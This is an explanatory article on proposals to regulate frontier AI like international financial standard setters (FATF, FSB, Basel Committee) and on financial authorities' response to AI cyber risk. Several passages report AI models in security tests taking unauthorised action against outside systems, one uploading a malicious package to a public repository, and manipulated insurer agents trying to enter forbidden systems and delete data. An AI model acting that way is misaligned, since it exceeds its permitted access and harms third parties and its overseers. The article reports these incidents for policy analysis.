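# Proposals to Regulate Frontier AI on the Model of International Financial Regulation

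## Frontier AI and the bodies that set financial rules

Several international bodies write rules for banks and other financial firms but cannot enforce them. Governments adopt the rules as national law, officials from other countries check the result, and a country that falls short can lose business. Since 2023, and more often in 2026, former regulators, researchers and some AI executives have proposed governing the most capable AI systems in much the same way. The most specific version is modeled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation.

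### What frontier AI is, and why its risks cross borders

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, called frontier developers. General-purpose models can write software, answer legal questions and plan tasks, whereas older AI systems each did one job. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* uses the term as shorthand for advanced general-purpose AI. The models that fit such a definition change every few months, which makes it awkward to use in a statute because legislators have to specify which companies the law covers.

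*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) contrasts two kinds of fixed threshold for regulation. The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum amount of computing power used to train a model, while a proposal from the developer Anthropic uses a company's finances. Thomas would start with any organisation that maintains a model trained on at least 10²⁶ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models on the market in July 2026 met that threshold. Because it measures the scale of training and gives little direct information about what a model can do, Thomas wants a capability test to replace it eventually. Thomas also wants a power to designate individual companies that arrange their affairs to stay below the threshold.

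Frontier AI's risks cross borders because its models are used across borders. A developer trains a model in one country and sells access to it over the internet in many others, and Thomas concedes that no blocking technique will stop a determined user from reaching a foreign model. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, after which anyone with the hardware can run a copy. The harm spreads in the same ways. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reported that during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, models had taken unauthorised action against outside organisations' systems. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes an August 2026 letter to the G20 group of large economies in which Andrew Bailey, the governor of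 the Bank of England, wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders". In longer passages quoted in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026), he argued that differences between countries' laws and cyber defences may become a weakness, because an incident in one place can do damage far beyond it. Bailey was writing about cyberattacks, where the argument is strongest. A government can handle some other AI harms, such as a chatbot's effect on children, largely through its own consumer law.

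### Soft law

Most international financial standards are soft law, meaning they are not legally binding until states write them into national law. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, whereas soft law rests on a looser promise by finance ministries, central banks or supervisors to change the law or the rulebook at home. Once they do, the rule binds every bank in the country. For example, a bank that skips an identity check breaks the national law that implements the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), but FATF itself has no legal claim against the bank.

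Three bodies work in this way and come up throughout the debate on AI. The other two, besides FATF, are the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities and standard setters for the G20, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and bank supervisors set international capital and liquidity standards for banks. All three disclaim legal force in their founding texts. Clause 48 of FATF's *Mandate* (2019) says that it is not intended to create legal rights or obligations, and Article 23 of the FSB's *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) uses nearly the same words. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, the committee has no formal supranational authority and relies on its members' commitments. The significance of a non-binding mandate is an open question for lawyers. An Oxford University Press commentary on FATF's previous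 mandate, *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), classifies the text as soft law and lists the significance of its non-binding nature as a core issue.

Calling FATF's standards "soft" law can be misleading. *Understanding the FATF* (2026), the Institute for Financial Integrity's guide for compliance staff, explains that FATF cannot enforce its standards, but that almost every government has endorsed them and people often see them as practically binding. Soft law can also become formally binding, as it did in 2019, when United Nations Security Council Resolution 2462 made it binding international law that countries must criminalise all types of terrorist financing, which was already a FATF principle. In *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), FATF's history for its thirtieth anniversary, its president at the time, Marshall Billingslea, counted this among the year's main advances.

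This kind of body appeals to people who worry about AI mainly because it can agree on a standard quickly, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty. However, a government can delay or weaken a standard without breaching international law.

### FATF, the FSB and the Basel Committee

| | FATF | FSB | Basel Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founded** | July 1989, by the G7 | April 2009, by the G20, out of a forum from 1999 | End of 1974, by the central bank governors of the G10 |
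| **What it sets** | Standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and proliferation | Mostly coordination; standards of its own where there is a gap | Minimum standards for bank regulation, above all capital and liquidity |
| **For whom** | Countries, which pass duties on to banks and other firms | National financial authorities and the standard-setting bodies | Supervisors, for their internationally active banks |
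| **Members** | 38 jurisdictions (one under suspension) and 2 regional organisations | Authorities from 24 jurisdictions, plus international bodies | 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions |
| **How it checks** | Published mutual evaluations; public lists | Peer reviews | Reviews of members' rules against the standard |
| **Legal force** | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own |

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 to keep drug traffickers from moving their profits through banks. Its 16 original members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other states with relevant experience. In its first report, FATF (1990) set out 40 Recommendations, and the following year it began monitoring whether its members were carrying them out. According to FATF's history, the body expanded its remit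 to terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to proliferation financing in 2012. It was formally temporary until April 2019, when ministers gave it an open-ended mandate.

The Recommendations are addressed to governments, but many of them cover what governments should require of companies. The best known is customer due diligence, often called "know your customer", which requires a company to identify its customers and judge the risk they pose. The Institute for Financial Integrity also lists requirements that firms keep transaction records for at least five years and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. The Recommendations also call for supervisors to have certain powers, including the power to inspect. Under a FATF-style standard for AI, a government would likewise supervise the developers on its territory and answer to other governments for how it does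 so.

FATF's working cycle has four steps. Its plenary, the meeting of all members, adopts or revises a standard by consensus. Each country then writes the standard into national law and gives its supervisors the powers to apply it. Some years later, assessors from other countries conduct a mutual evaluation, which covers both technical compliance (whether the country has the required laws and powers) and effectiveness (whether they produce the intended results). Finally, FATF places countries with serious shortcomings on either the grey list (officially "Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring") or the black list ("High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action"), both of which are public. Under one of the Recommendations, financial firms should take special precautions with higher-risk countries, so a listing affects how banks elsewhere treat a country's business.

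This cycle now extends far beyond FATF's founding members. Sanjay Malhotra, the governor of India's central bank, put the membership at 40 and the number of jurisdictions using the standards at over 200 (Malhotra (2025), in *Address*). Nine regional bodies modelled on FATF cover the countries outside its membership. The United States and China are both full members, and both were due to host assessors in 2026. Russia is still listed as a member, but its membership has been suspended since February 2023.

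Advocates of an AI equivalent of FATF sometimes misstate its origins. In *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who once chaired FATF's risk group and headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, writes of "the G20's FATF". The G20 has endorsed FATF's standards many times, but FATF is ten years older than the G20. This matters a little for the design of an AI body because FATF began as a small club of mostly rich, like-minded states and added others later. Its record is therefore weaker evidence of whether a group as mixed as the G20 could agree on a standard from scratch.

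G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set up the Financial Stability Forum in February 1999. At the London summit in April 2009, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders turned it into the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and gave it a wider mandate. Its members include finance ministries, central banks, market regulators, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the main standard setters, such as the Basel Committee. The FSB looks for weaknesses in the financial system as a whole and pushes the specialist bodies to deal with them. Under its charter, it develops standards itself when a gap threatens financial stability and the subject either belongs to no other body or cuts across several sectors. Members commit to implementing international financial standards and undergoing peer reviews, and the FSB reports to the G20 on how well they meet these commitments.

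The Basel Committee is the oldest of the three. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, established it at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt disrupted currency and banking markets in several countries. The Committee first sought to ensure that no foreign branch of a bank escaped supervision. A 1975 agreement, the Concordat, divided responsibility for these branches between supervisors at home and abroad. The Committee later turned to capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Its 1988 accord, Basel I, called for capital worth at least 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. The Committee says that virtually every country with internationally active banks introduced the accord, including countries that were not members.

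Basel II followed in 2004. Basel III responded to the crisis of 2007–09, with its core agreed in 2010 and the full package finished in 2017. The committee had already been meeting for more than thirty years when the crisis began, and it was revising an existing rulebook, so Basel III is weak evidence that governments can build a regime quickly after a disaster. The committee's founding within months of Herstatt is better evidence, although the committee first produced a set of principles for sharing work, not a capital rule.

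### Three ideas that people confuse

"Regulating AI like finance" can mean having financial authorities protect the financial system from AI, creating an AI body structured like a financial one, or using market access to enforce AI rules. These approaches require different powers from different institutions, and an argument for one may not support the others.

**Financial authorities acting on AI.** These institutions already exist, and their concern is the safety of the financial system. The FSB (2026) published Bailey's August letter, which he wrote as its chair, and said it was looking at what it could do about frontier AI "within its mandate and expertise". The FSB's *Reports to the G20* also include 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. FATF's interest is narrower. In its *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026), ministers listed AI among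 the emerging technologies that criminals misuse for fraud. None of this makes either body a regulator of AI developers. Bailey did urge G20 governments to support the safe release of models, which goes well beyond banking, but he was advising governments about their own powers.

Some proposals would create **a new AI body built like a financial one**, though it need not deal with money. Wagman's proposal is of this kind, as is any proposal for a FATF-style body that would set AI safety standards, review countries against them and attach consequences to failure, all without a treaty. Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, has suggested a technocratic body closer to the FSB, which would assess systemic vulnerabilities in AI and coordinate the response. It would work closely with large technology companies, on the reasoning that they matter to geopolitical stability as the biggest banks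 matter to financial stability.

A separate set of American proposals from 2026 also takes finance as its model. They copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency. Thomas proposed an AI version in April. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea over the next three months, and in July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for one. In Thomas's design, membership is compulsory and the rules have the force of law within the United States. A FINRA for AI could not by itself hold any other government to a standard, but it could fit under an international regime as the national regulator whose work foreign assessors would review.

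**Market access as the means of enforcement.** A state with a large market can refuse entry to AI products that do not meet its rules, without needing an international body. Thomas proposes that Congress bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a closed foreign model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) until the American regulator has certified the version sold in the United States. Thomas expects this to work better on businesses than on individuals, who can get around a block, and argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

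An international regime can also use market access to encourage compliance. In Wagman's version, countries and companies that comply gain trust, cooperation and entry to markets, while those that do not comply face growing disadvantages. Under jurisdictional certification, a more formal variant, an international body would certify countries whose own regulation of AI companies meets the common standard, and other states would admit AI products only from those countries. FATF cannot itself deny market access. It publishes its lists, and the pressure on a listed country comes from how other governments and their banks respond.

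## The argument for using finance as the model

Wagman argued for copying FATF in *Fortune* magazine in May 2026. She argues that a company or country that holds back alone only falls behind, so restraint has to be collective. She thinks nuclear arms control, the most common comparison, fits AI badly because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. She thinks finance fits better because banks compete fiercely yet share risks that no single bank can contain, and because FATF changed behaviour without a treaty.

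Besides chairing FATF's risk group, Wagman led international coordination against the financing of the Islamic State group, helped to shape the rules for cryptocurrency and evaluated countries' compliance. She also founded Integria AI, and at the time of her April 2025 interview (Wagman 2025) she was chief regulatory and compliance officer at Rapyd, a financial technology firm. She knows the reviews first-hand, but she is judging a system she helped to build, and she has a business in the field she wants governments to regulate.

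### Why restraint has to be collective

Frontier developers already have internal safety policies, which Wagman calls serious efforts. But she objects that each company sets its own thresholds and decides how much to disclose, while its rivals may do less. She sees the same problem among governments, since none can credibly hold back its companies unless China and any other major AI power accept a comparable commitment.

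*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), a working paper for the United Nations University, had already described this as a "tragedy of the commons". In the classic version, herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding an animal and all of them share the damage. Here the shared resource is society's limited capacity to adapt to new technology. A developer that pushes ahead is rewarded at once, while the harm comes later and falls on everyone. Hausenloy and Dennis use this to explain why the heads of leading AI companies kept building systems despite having publicly warned about them, in some cases before they founded their companies.

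Anthropic's policy supports the premise. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) separated the safeguards it will adopt whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and warned that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. For example, the research organisation RAND says the level of security it has described for stopping the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

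A company abandoning a burdensome promise has an obvious reason to call it futile. The same announcement also contains evidence against the strongest form of Wagman's premise. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. Anthropic also unilaterally introduced safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls reasonable cost. One company's restraint can therefore spread when the burden is small. The collective-action argument is much stronger for more burdensome measures, such as a long pause.

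This argument alone does not justify an international body, because when all the competitors operate under one government, that government can bind them with an ordinary law. Hausenloy and Dennis observed in 2023 that a few American firms dominated development, so a US statute could have solved much of the problem between companies. The case for a body like FATF rests on competition between states, and above all on the worry that developers elsewhere would overtake those slowed by a national law.

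### Nuclear control and finance compared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to civil nuclear facilities to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, have proposed an equivalent for AI. Wagman replies that nuclear weapons came out of state programmes, whose facilities outsiders could identify and whose tests they could verify.

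The physical differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter as much. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI is essentially software, so it leaves no such trace. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others can't get without them. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips. A handful of firms dominate their supply, but smugglers have moved large numbers to China, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs.

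Wagman's contrast is nevertheless too sharp. Training a frontier model still takes many specialised chips, and Hausenloy and Dennis list the possibility of tracking them as an attraction of the IAEA model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an agency that would write safeguard standards, monitor and inspect frontier AI, and share access to its benefits. The nuclear comparison works better for training models, which needs large facilities, than for using them, which can happen anywhere.

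| | Nuclear control | Financial crime rules | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who does the work** | Mostly states | Banks and other firms | Mostly private companies |
| **What outsiders can track** | Plutonium, uranium, facilities | Customers and transactions | Chips and data centres, but hardly any copies of models |
| **What governments want to stop** | Diversion to weapons | Criminals' use of lawful services | Misuse, accidents and loss of control |
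| **What participants need from others** | Materials and technology | Accounts at foreign banks | Chips, cloud computing and customers |

The flaws of the nuclear model are only weak evidence for the financial one. Afina and Lewis prefer bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN's climate science panel. The AI Frontiers commentary favours the FDA, the ITU and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Neither recommends a financial body. Hausenloy and Dennis also see several problems with an IAEA for AI that would affect a FATF-style body too. States have not agreed on what a safe model is, only a few dozen leading experts were running evaluations when Hausenloy and Dennis wrote, and the technology changes faster than international organisations work.

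Wagman's positive case for finance starts from the way banks compete across borders while connected in real time. She writes of "systemic risk from terrorism financing and financial crime", which merges two problems that different bodies handle. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) recounts that EU law defines systemic risk in finance as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. The FSB and the Basel Committee deal with that risk. FATF exists to keep criminals from using banks, and a bank can launder a lot of money without threatening any other bank. The Basel Committee is therefore the more natural model if the fear is that one developer's failure could bring down others, while FATF is the closer match if the fear is that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI.

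Her last premise, that FATF changed behaviour at scale without a treaty, is plausible, but her *Fortune* article gives little evidence for it. She notes that more than 120 countries have adopted the cryptocurrency framework she worked on. This shows that governments will write FATF's rules into law, but it is weaker evidence of how much laundering the rules prevent, which is why FATF assesses effectiveness separately from technical compliance.

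Avoiding a treaty still has clear advantages. *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, an earlier plan from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes a G20 forum in which national regulators would review one another. It rules out a treaty because ratification is difficult and many people distrust international institutions. But a body set up without a treaty can still be slow if it decides by consensus, as FATF does. Hausenloy and Dennis say ICAO takes two years on average to adopt a new standard, and they blame its lengthy search for consensus.

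### Wagman's four parts

Wagman's design begins with shared norms on risks that governments already agree about. The norms then become criteria for real-world results, because she expects any prescribed technical process to be obsolete within months. Independent panels, with members from the public and private sectors, judge whether companies and states meet the criteria. The panels' findings have consequences, including for access to markets.

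She proposes the panels and the consequences to address the collective-action problem. A government that restrains its own developers needs to know whether others are doing the same and to expect that those who cheat will lose more than they gain, and norms alone can't assure it of either.

Wagman's panels would go further than FATF's assessors, who review countries and leave individual banks to national supervisors. The panels would also judge companies, so a developer might have to open its records to foreigners and perhaps to people who work for its rivals. Excluding people from industry would be hard because a few private companies employ most of those with the relevant expertise. Wagman does not specify who would choose the panels or how they would handle conflicts of interest.

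The outcome criteria also transfer to AI less easily than she suggests. Money laundering is common, so assessors can judge whether a country's laws are working by its investigations, convictions and seized assets. There is no comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics, and a country that has never had one may be well regulated or just lucky. Assessors would have to rely on tests of the models instead. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results do not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies take so much time that more powerful models are released before the studies finish.

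Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential and proposes that a broader coalition, such as the G20, turn it into lasting pressure.

### Two other versions of the argument

Var Shankar (2024), in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, looked to FATF for a way to extend the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 launched the process in May 2023, and it produced principles and a code of conduct for organisations working with advanced AI. China was not involved. Shankar, writing for the non-profit Responsible AI Institute, noted that FATF also started in the G7 and now has China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia among its members. The lesson for AI would be to agree on rules in a small group and admit others later.

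Shankar also compared the AI safety institutes that several governments were setting up with financial intelligence units, the national agencies that investigate suspicious transactions. FATF encouraged countries to create these units with similar standards and methods, and Shankar credits their cooperation with giving FATF's principles "teeth". The comparison leaves out a difference in powers. Banks must report suspicious transactions by law, but Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the US institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has no authority to demand reports of AI incidents.

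Unlike Wagman, Shankar discusses FATF's faults in some detail. Critics say it generates too many requirements and reacts slowly to new kinds of financial crime. Shankar also accepts that FATF's lists would not transfer easily to AI, since they work by reducing the flow of money into a country. The G7 might instead limit access to advanced AI, or to the cloud computing behind it, in countries where the use of AI seems risky. This would hurt countries that buy their AI from abroad. A country with its own frontier developers would suffer much less, although its conduct matters most.

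Two years after Shankar wrote, the G7 had produced principles and codes of conduct but no enforceable regulation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. At its June 2026 summit in Évian, the heads of the leading AI companies had lunch with the heads of government, and Demis Hassabis called for a standards body led by the United States in cooperation with other democracies.

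In a Brookings Institution commentary, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler argues that governments should accept the offer only if government and civil society help write the standards and compliance is compulsory. Industry standards usually cover technical matters, such as how one company's software connects to another's. Wheeler would add rules on how AI companies behave in the market, including access to computing power for other firms, connections for application developers and audits of company conduct.

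Wheeler cites FATF and the Basel Committee as precedents for enforcement. He wrongly says that the G7 created the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis, when it was already more than thirty years old. The precedent still supports his main point, because national regulators did enforce the Basel III capital rules on banks. It gives less support to the rules on market conduct. FATF gained wide acceptance with a narrow task that few governments would openly oppose. Opening up access to computing power would benefit some of the companies that governments regard as national assets and harm others, and a body that took on both jobs might find it harder to agree on either.

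### Where AI differs from finance

Money laundering was an easy target for a common standard because it serves other crimes and no government defends it in public. AI development, by contrast, is lawful, and governments compete to attract it. Anthropic said that government action on safety had been slow partly because the political climate favours growth and competitiveness. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, draws a lesson from nuclear history that also applies here: states act together only after they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible.

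Advocates of the financial model can answer that banking is also lawful and valued. FATF makes banks guard against customers who abuse their services, without trying to shrink the industry. On this view, misuse is the AI equivalent of money laundering. SCSP accordingly gave top priority to preventing fraud and bioterrorism by non-state actors, arguing that such crimes harm every country. The answer fails for dangers that involve no criminal, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. In that case the developer is the source of the risk, and governments would have to restrain an activity they are trying to promote.

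A second difference is that banks need their competitors more than frontier AI developers do. A bank that wants to send dollars abroad normally needs an account at another bank, and if foreign banks decide its country is risky, they can charge more, ask more questions or close the account. A frontier developer can train and sell a model without any such service from its rivals. Mehta notes that AI has no market in which business partners constantly price a laboratory's risk.

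Developers depend on a chain of companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States for the most advanced chips. A coalition that included those countries' governments could make access to the chips conditional on safety. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested something related at Évian, listing access to frontier models and trade in chips among the areas of cooperation, with China left out. Unlike FATF's leverage, this kind belongs to a few governments and would be of little use against them. It may also be temporary, because Chinese firms have strong reasons to develop substitutes.

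Safety researchers worry most that, unlike a failure in finance, a single AI failure could be irreversible. FATF can tolerate discovering failures late because a bank that lets a trafficker's money through does real but limited damage, and assessors can press the country to fix its laws at the next review. But once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Mehta adds that central banks can lend freely in a financial crisis, but no comparable rescue exists if a misaligned system (one with aims its developers did not intend) spreads. AI capabilities also advance in weeks or months, while credit cycles take years.

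The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to check models before release, and perhaps before training. Belfield expects that national regimes may at some point require approval for the largest training runs, audits of data centres and independent tests during training. These measures are much more like nuclear inspections than periodic reviews of a country's laws, so anyone who takes irreversible harm seriously ends up closer to the model that Wagman rejects. How much this weakens her argument depends on the harm. Governments can correct mistakes about AI-assisted fraud, for instance. In 2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. The break-ins during security tests in 2026 make serious damage more plausible, but they fall well short of an irreversible catastrophe.

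### Copying a whole model or borrowing parts

Hausenloy and Dennis conclude that no existing institution can be "copy-pasted" to deal with frontier AI. They examined the IAEA, ICAO, the physics laboratory CERN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and found each too slow, too weak or designed for a different problem. FATF, which they did not examine, avoids some of their objections. It needs no treaty, and its standards reach private firms through national law, so it avoids their criticism that the IAEA deals only with states. Their objection about speed still applies to FATF. They recommend that the UN itself only build norms and consensus, and leave technical regulation to others.

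They also suggest a reply to their own objection, which is to combine features of several institutions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes verification and reporting from the IAEA, urgent warnings from the convention on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident, and transparent procedures from the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system. GovAI, a research centre, drew on ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and FATF for its proposed International AI Organization.

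Mehta adapts six mechanisms from the Basel framework, keeping each one's function but not its financial form. Basel III can require banks to hold more capital when credit is growing fast, so Mehta would tighten safety requirements when capabilities across the AI industry are rising fast. Mehta would also adapt the plans that large banks keep for their own orderly failure into plans for shutting down a dangerous model. Auditors can at least check a bank's capital against its balance sheet, but AI has no equivalent quantity. Mehta concedes that the proposed measures could look rigorous but give false assurance, and wants to test them in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them.

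Some writers would divide the work among several organisations. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for common standards and proposed exploring a new international institution for AI. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the standards but has doubts about the institution. He prefers the internet's model, in which separate bodies set technical standards and allocate addresses. A network that ignores the internet's shared protocols cuts itself off, but AI safety standards lack this advantage because a developer can ignore them and go on selling its product.

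Borrowing from an institution also has limits because its parts often depend on one another. LawAI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, leaves the compatibility of different functions to further research. Governments heed FATF's reviews largely because a listing may follow. A body that copied only the reviews could produce expert reports that governments were free to ignore, the weakness Hausenloy and Dennis found in the IPCC.

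## What financial authorities can do about frontier AI now

Governments would need time to set up any new AI body, but central banks and financial supervisors already have legal powers over banks and, in some places, over the technology companies that banks depend on. They can use those powers now to make banks harder to disable and quicker to recover, but not to stop a developer from releasing a model.

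### How a frontier model could disturb finance

Hacking into a bank takes skilled people, who are scarce and expensive. A model that can find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it does part of their work, so more people can attempt an attack and each attempt costs less. In his August letter to the G20, Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". Speed matters because once a flaw becomes known, the software company has to write a correction, called a patch, and every bank has to install it before an attacker uses the flaw.

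An attack on one bank mostly hurts that bank and its customers, but many banks rent computing power from the same few cloud companies and run the same software, so one flaw can let attackers into many banks at once and endanger the whole system. Customers can often get around a failure at one bank by paying through another, but not if the second bank is down too because it uses the same supplier. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey believes dependence on a handful of technology providers could undermine confidence across the system. Martin reported that Bailey told firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms".

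A loss of confidence could do more damage than the attack itself. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it cannot repay every customer on the same day. Customers who doubt the bank's records of their balances have a reason to withdraw their money before others do. Martin describes a worst case of this kind from the British government's 2026 *National Risk Register*, in which attackers overwrite the data on hard drives in the financial infrastructure and people who no longer trust their account balances withdraw their money. Restoring the systems could take years. Bailey therefore wants firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them.

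Defenders can also cause disruption when they patch software. FSB members meeting in London on 1 June 2026 agreed that patching was important but warned that hasty or careless patching could spread the problem, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), a Japanese news report on the FSB's meetings. If AI finds flaws much faster, banks will have to choose more often between running software with a known hole and changing it without enough testing.

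The evidence is stronger for the early steps in this chain than for the later ones. Models can find and exploit flaws, and software companies such as Microsoft have been issuing more patches. But when Martin wrote on 1 September, nobody had observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws, and the run on the banks remains a planning scenario. Defenders can use the same models, and the FSB is examining how financial firms could use them safely.

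AI could also hurt finance without a cyberattack. At its meeting in Basel on 16 and 17 November, the FSB pointed to a surge in borrowing to fund AI investment. If AI companies' revenues or valuations disappoint, some borrowers may default. A year earlier, the FSB had worried mainly about the high prices of AI-related securities, according to 日本時事新聞. Supervisors already have tools for bad loans, such as making banks hold more capital, and would need them even if every AI model were safe.

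### Bailey's letters to the G20

Officials had been growing more worried for months before Bailey wrote. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* traces the concern about cyberattacks on finance partly to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model. The break-ins during security tests followed that summer. Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), covers four cases. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Programmers, including those at banks, build on code from such repositories, so a package like this could reach a bank that had no dealings with the AI developer.

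Bailey's letter, dated 28 August, was published on 31 August, ahead of a G20 meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. He described models with "increasingly sophisticated autonomy and problem-solving abilities, as well as threat capabilities" (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He gave financial firms the conventional advice to plan for recovery and check that important suppliers are resilient. He also wanted governments to treat the safe release of models "as a priority", in the words of the FSB's announcement, and noted that many countries still had no safeguards for developing, releasing and deploying advanced models.

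The FSB cannot provide those safeguards within its mandate, and in most countries none of its member authorities can license an AI model. But the finance ministers who received Bailey's letter sit in cabinets and control budgets, and they can press colleagues for an AI law even though they could not administer one.

Bailey's next letter, published on 12 October before a G20 meeting in Bangkok, introduced the FSB's finished work for the year. The FSB's announcement, reproduced in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026), lists AI among the main risks and promises more work in 2027 on safe adoption across the financial system, but does not mention the release of models. The change of emphasis may mean little, since Bailey was presenting reports that the G20 had requested, but it does show that the FSB's regular work is on adoption.

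At the Basel meeting in November, the FSB's members said that advanced models had raised the risk to the financial system. They discussed further work on keeping services running, on AI and fraud, and on whether to revise earlier FSB documents in light of newer models. All of this work concerns what banks and their supervisors do after a model exists. The FSB will publish its 2027 work plan early that year, when Britain holds the G20 presidency.

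Financial authorities can also run joint exercises without any new law. In April 2024, the G7's financial authorities rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack affecting several countries. In such an exercise, officials practise deciding whom to call, what to tell the public and which services to restore first. An exercise built around frontier AI could assume that many banks lose the same supplier on the same morning. Officials would learn where communication breaks down, but not whether a given model is capable of such an attack. That requires tests of the model itself, which financial authorities mostly depend on developers and AI safety institutes to run.

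### The 12 sound practices

The FSB's main product on AI in 2026 is a set of recommendations for banks, insurers, asset managers and other financial firms. The FSB published a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. The United States, which held the G20 presidency, had asked for the work.

The first four practices concern the firm as a whole. The board should decide how AI fits the firm's strategy and risk appetite, make specific people responsible for it, add AI to existing risk management, and keep staff skills up to date. The next six cover a single use of AI from first idea to daily operation. The firm judges how important and risky the use is, chooses a suitable model, checks the data, assesses how well it can explain the results, tests performance, and decides how much human supervision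 to provide. The last two deal with cyber risk and outside suppliers.

Most of the examples in the draft are very different from the dangers in Bailey's August letter. A regional bank used machine learning to spot small businesses that were running short of cash. In 2022 it flagged over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. Another bank cut the time for a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The risks in such cases include decisions that are wrong, biased or impossible to explain to the customer, and good management inside the bank can reduce all of them.

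In its June announcement, the FSB (2026) acknowledged that the practices were not developed to address the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help firms respond to them. The clearest example is Practice 11, which encourages firms to include AI-assisted attacks in their tests and to share information about threats. Practice 12 covers a firm's dependence on outside AI companies, including what happens if one stops providing its service.

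The final version gives more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and to documentation, transparency and suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). It includes a case from a large life insurance company, where testers manipulated agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. This is closer to the frontier problem, but the advice is still for the insurer that deploys the agent and places no duties on the company that trained the underlying model.

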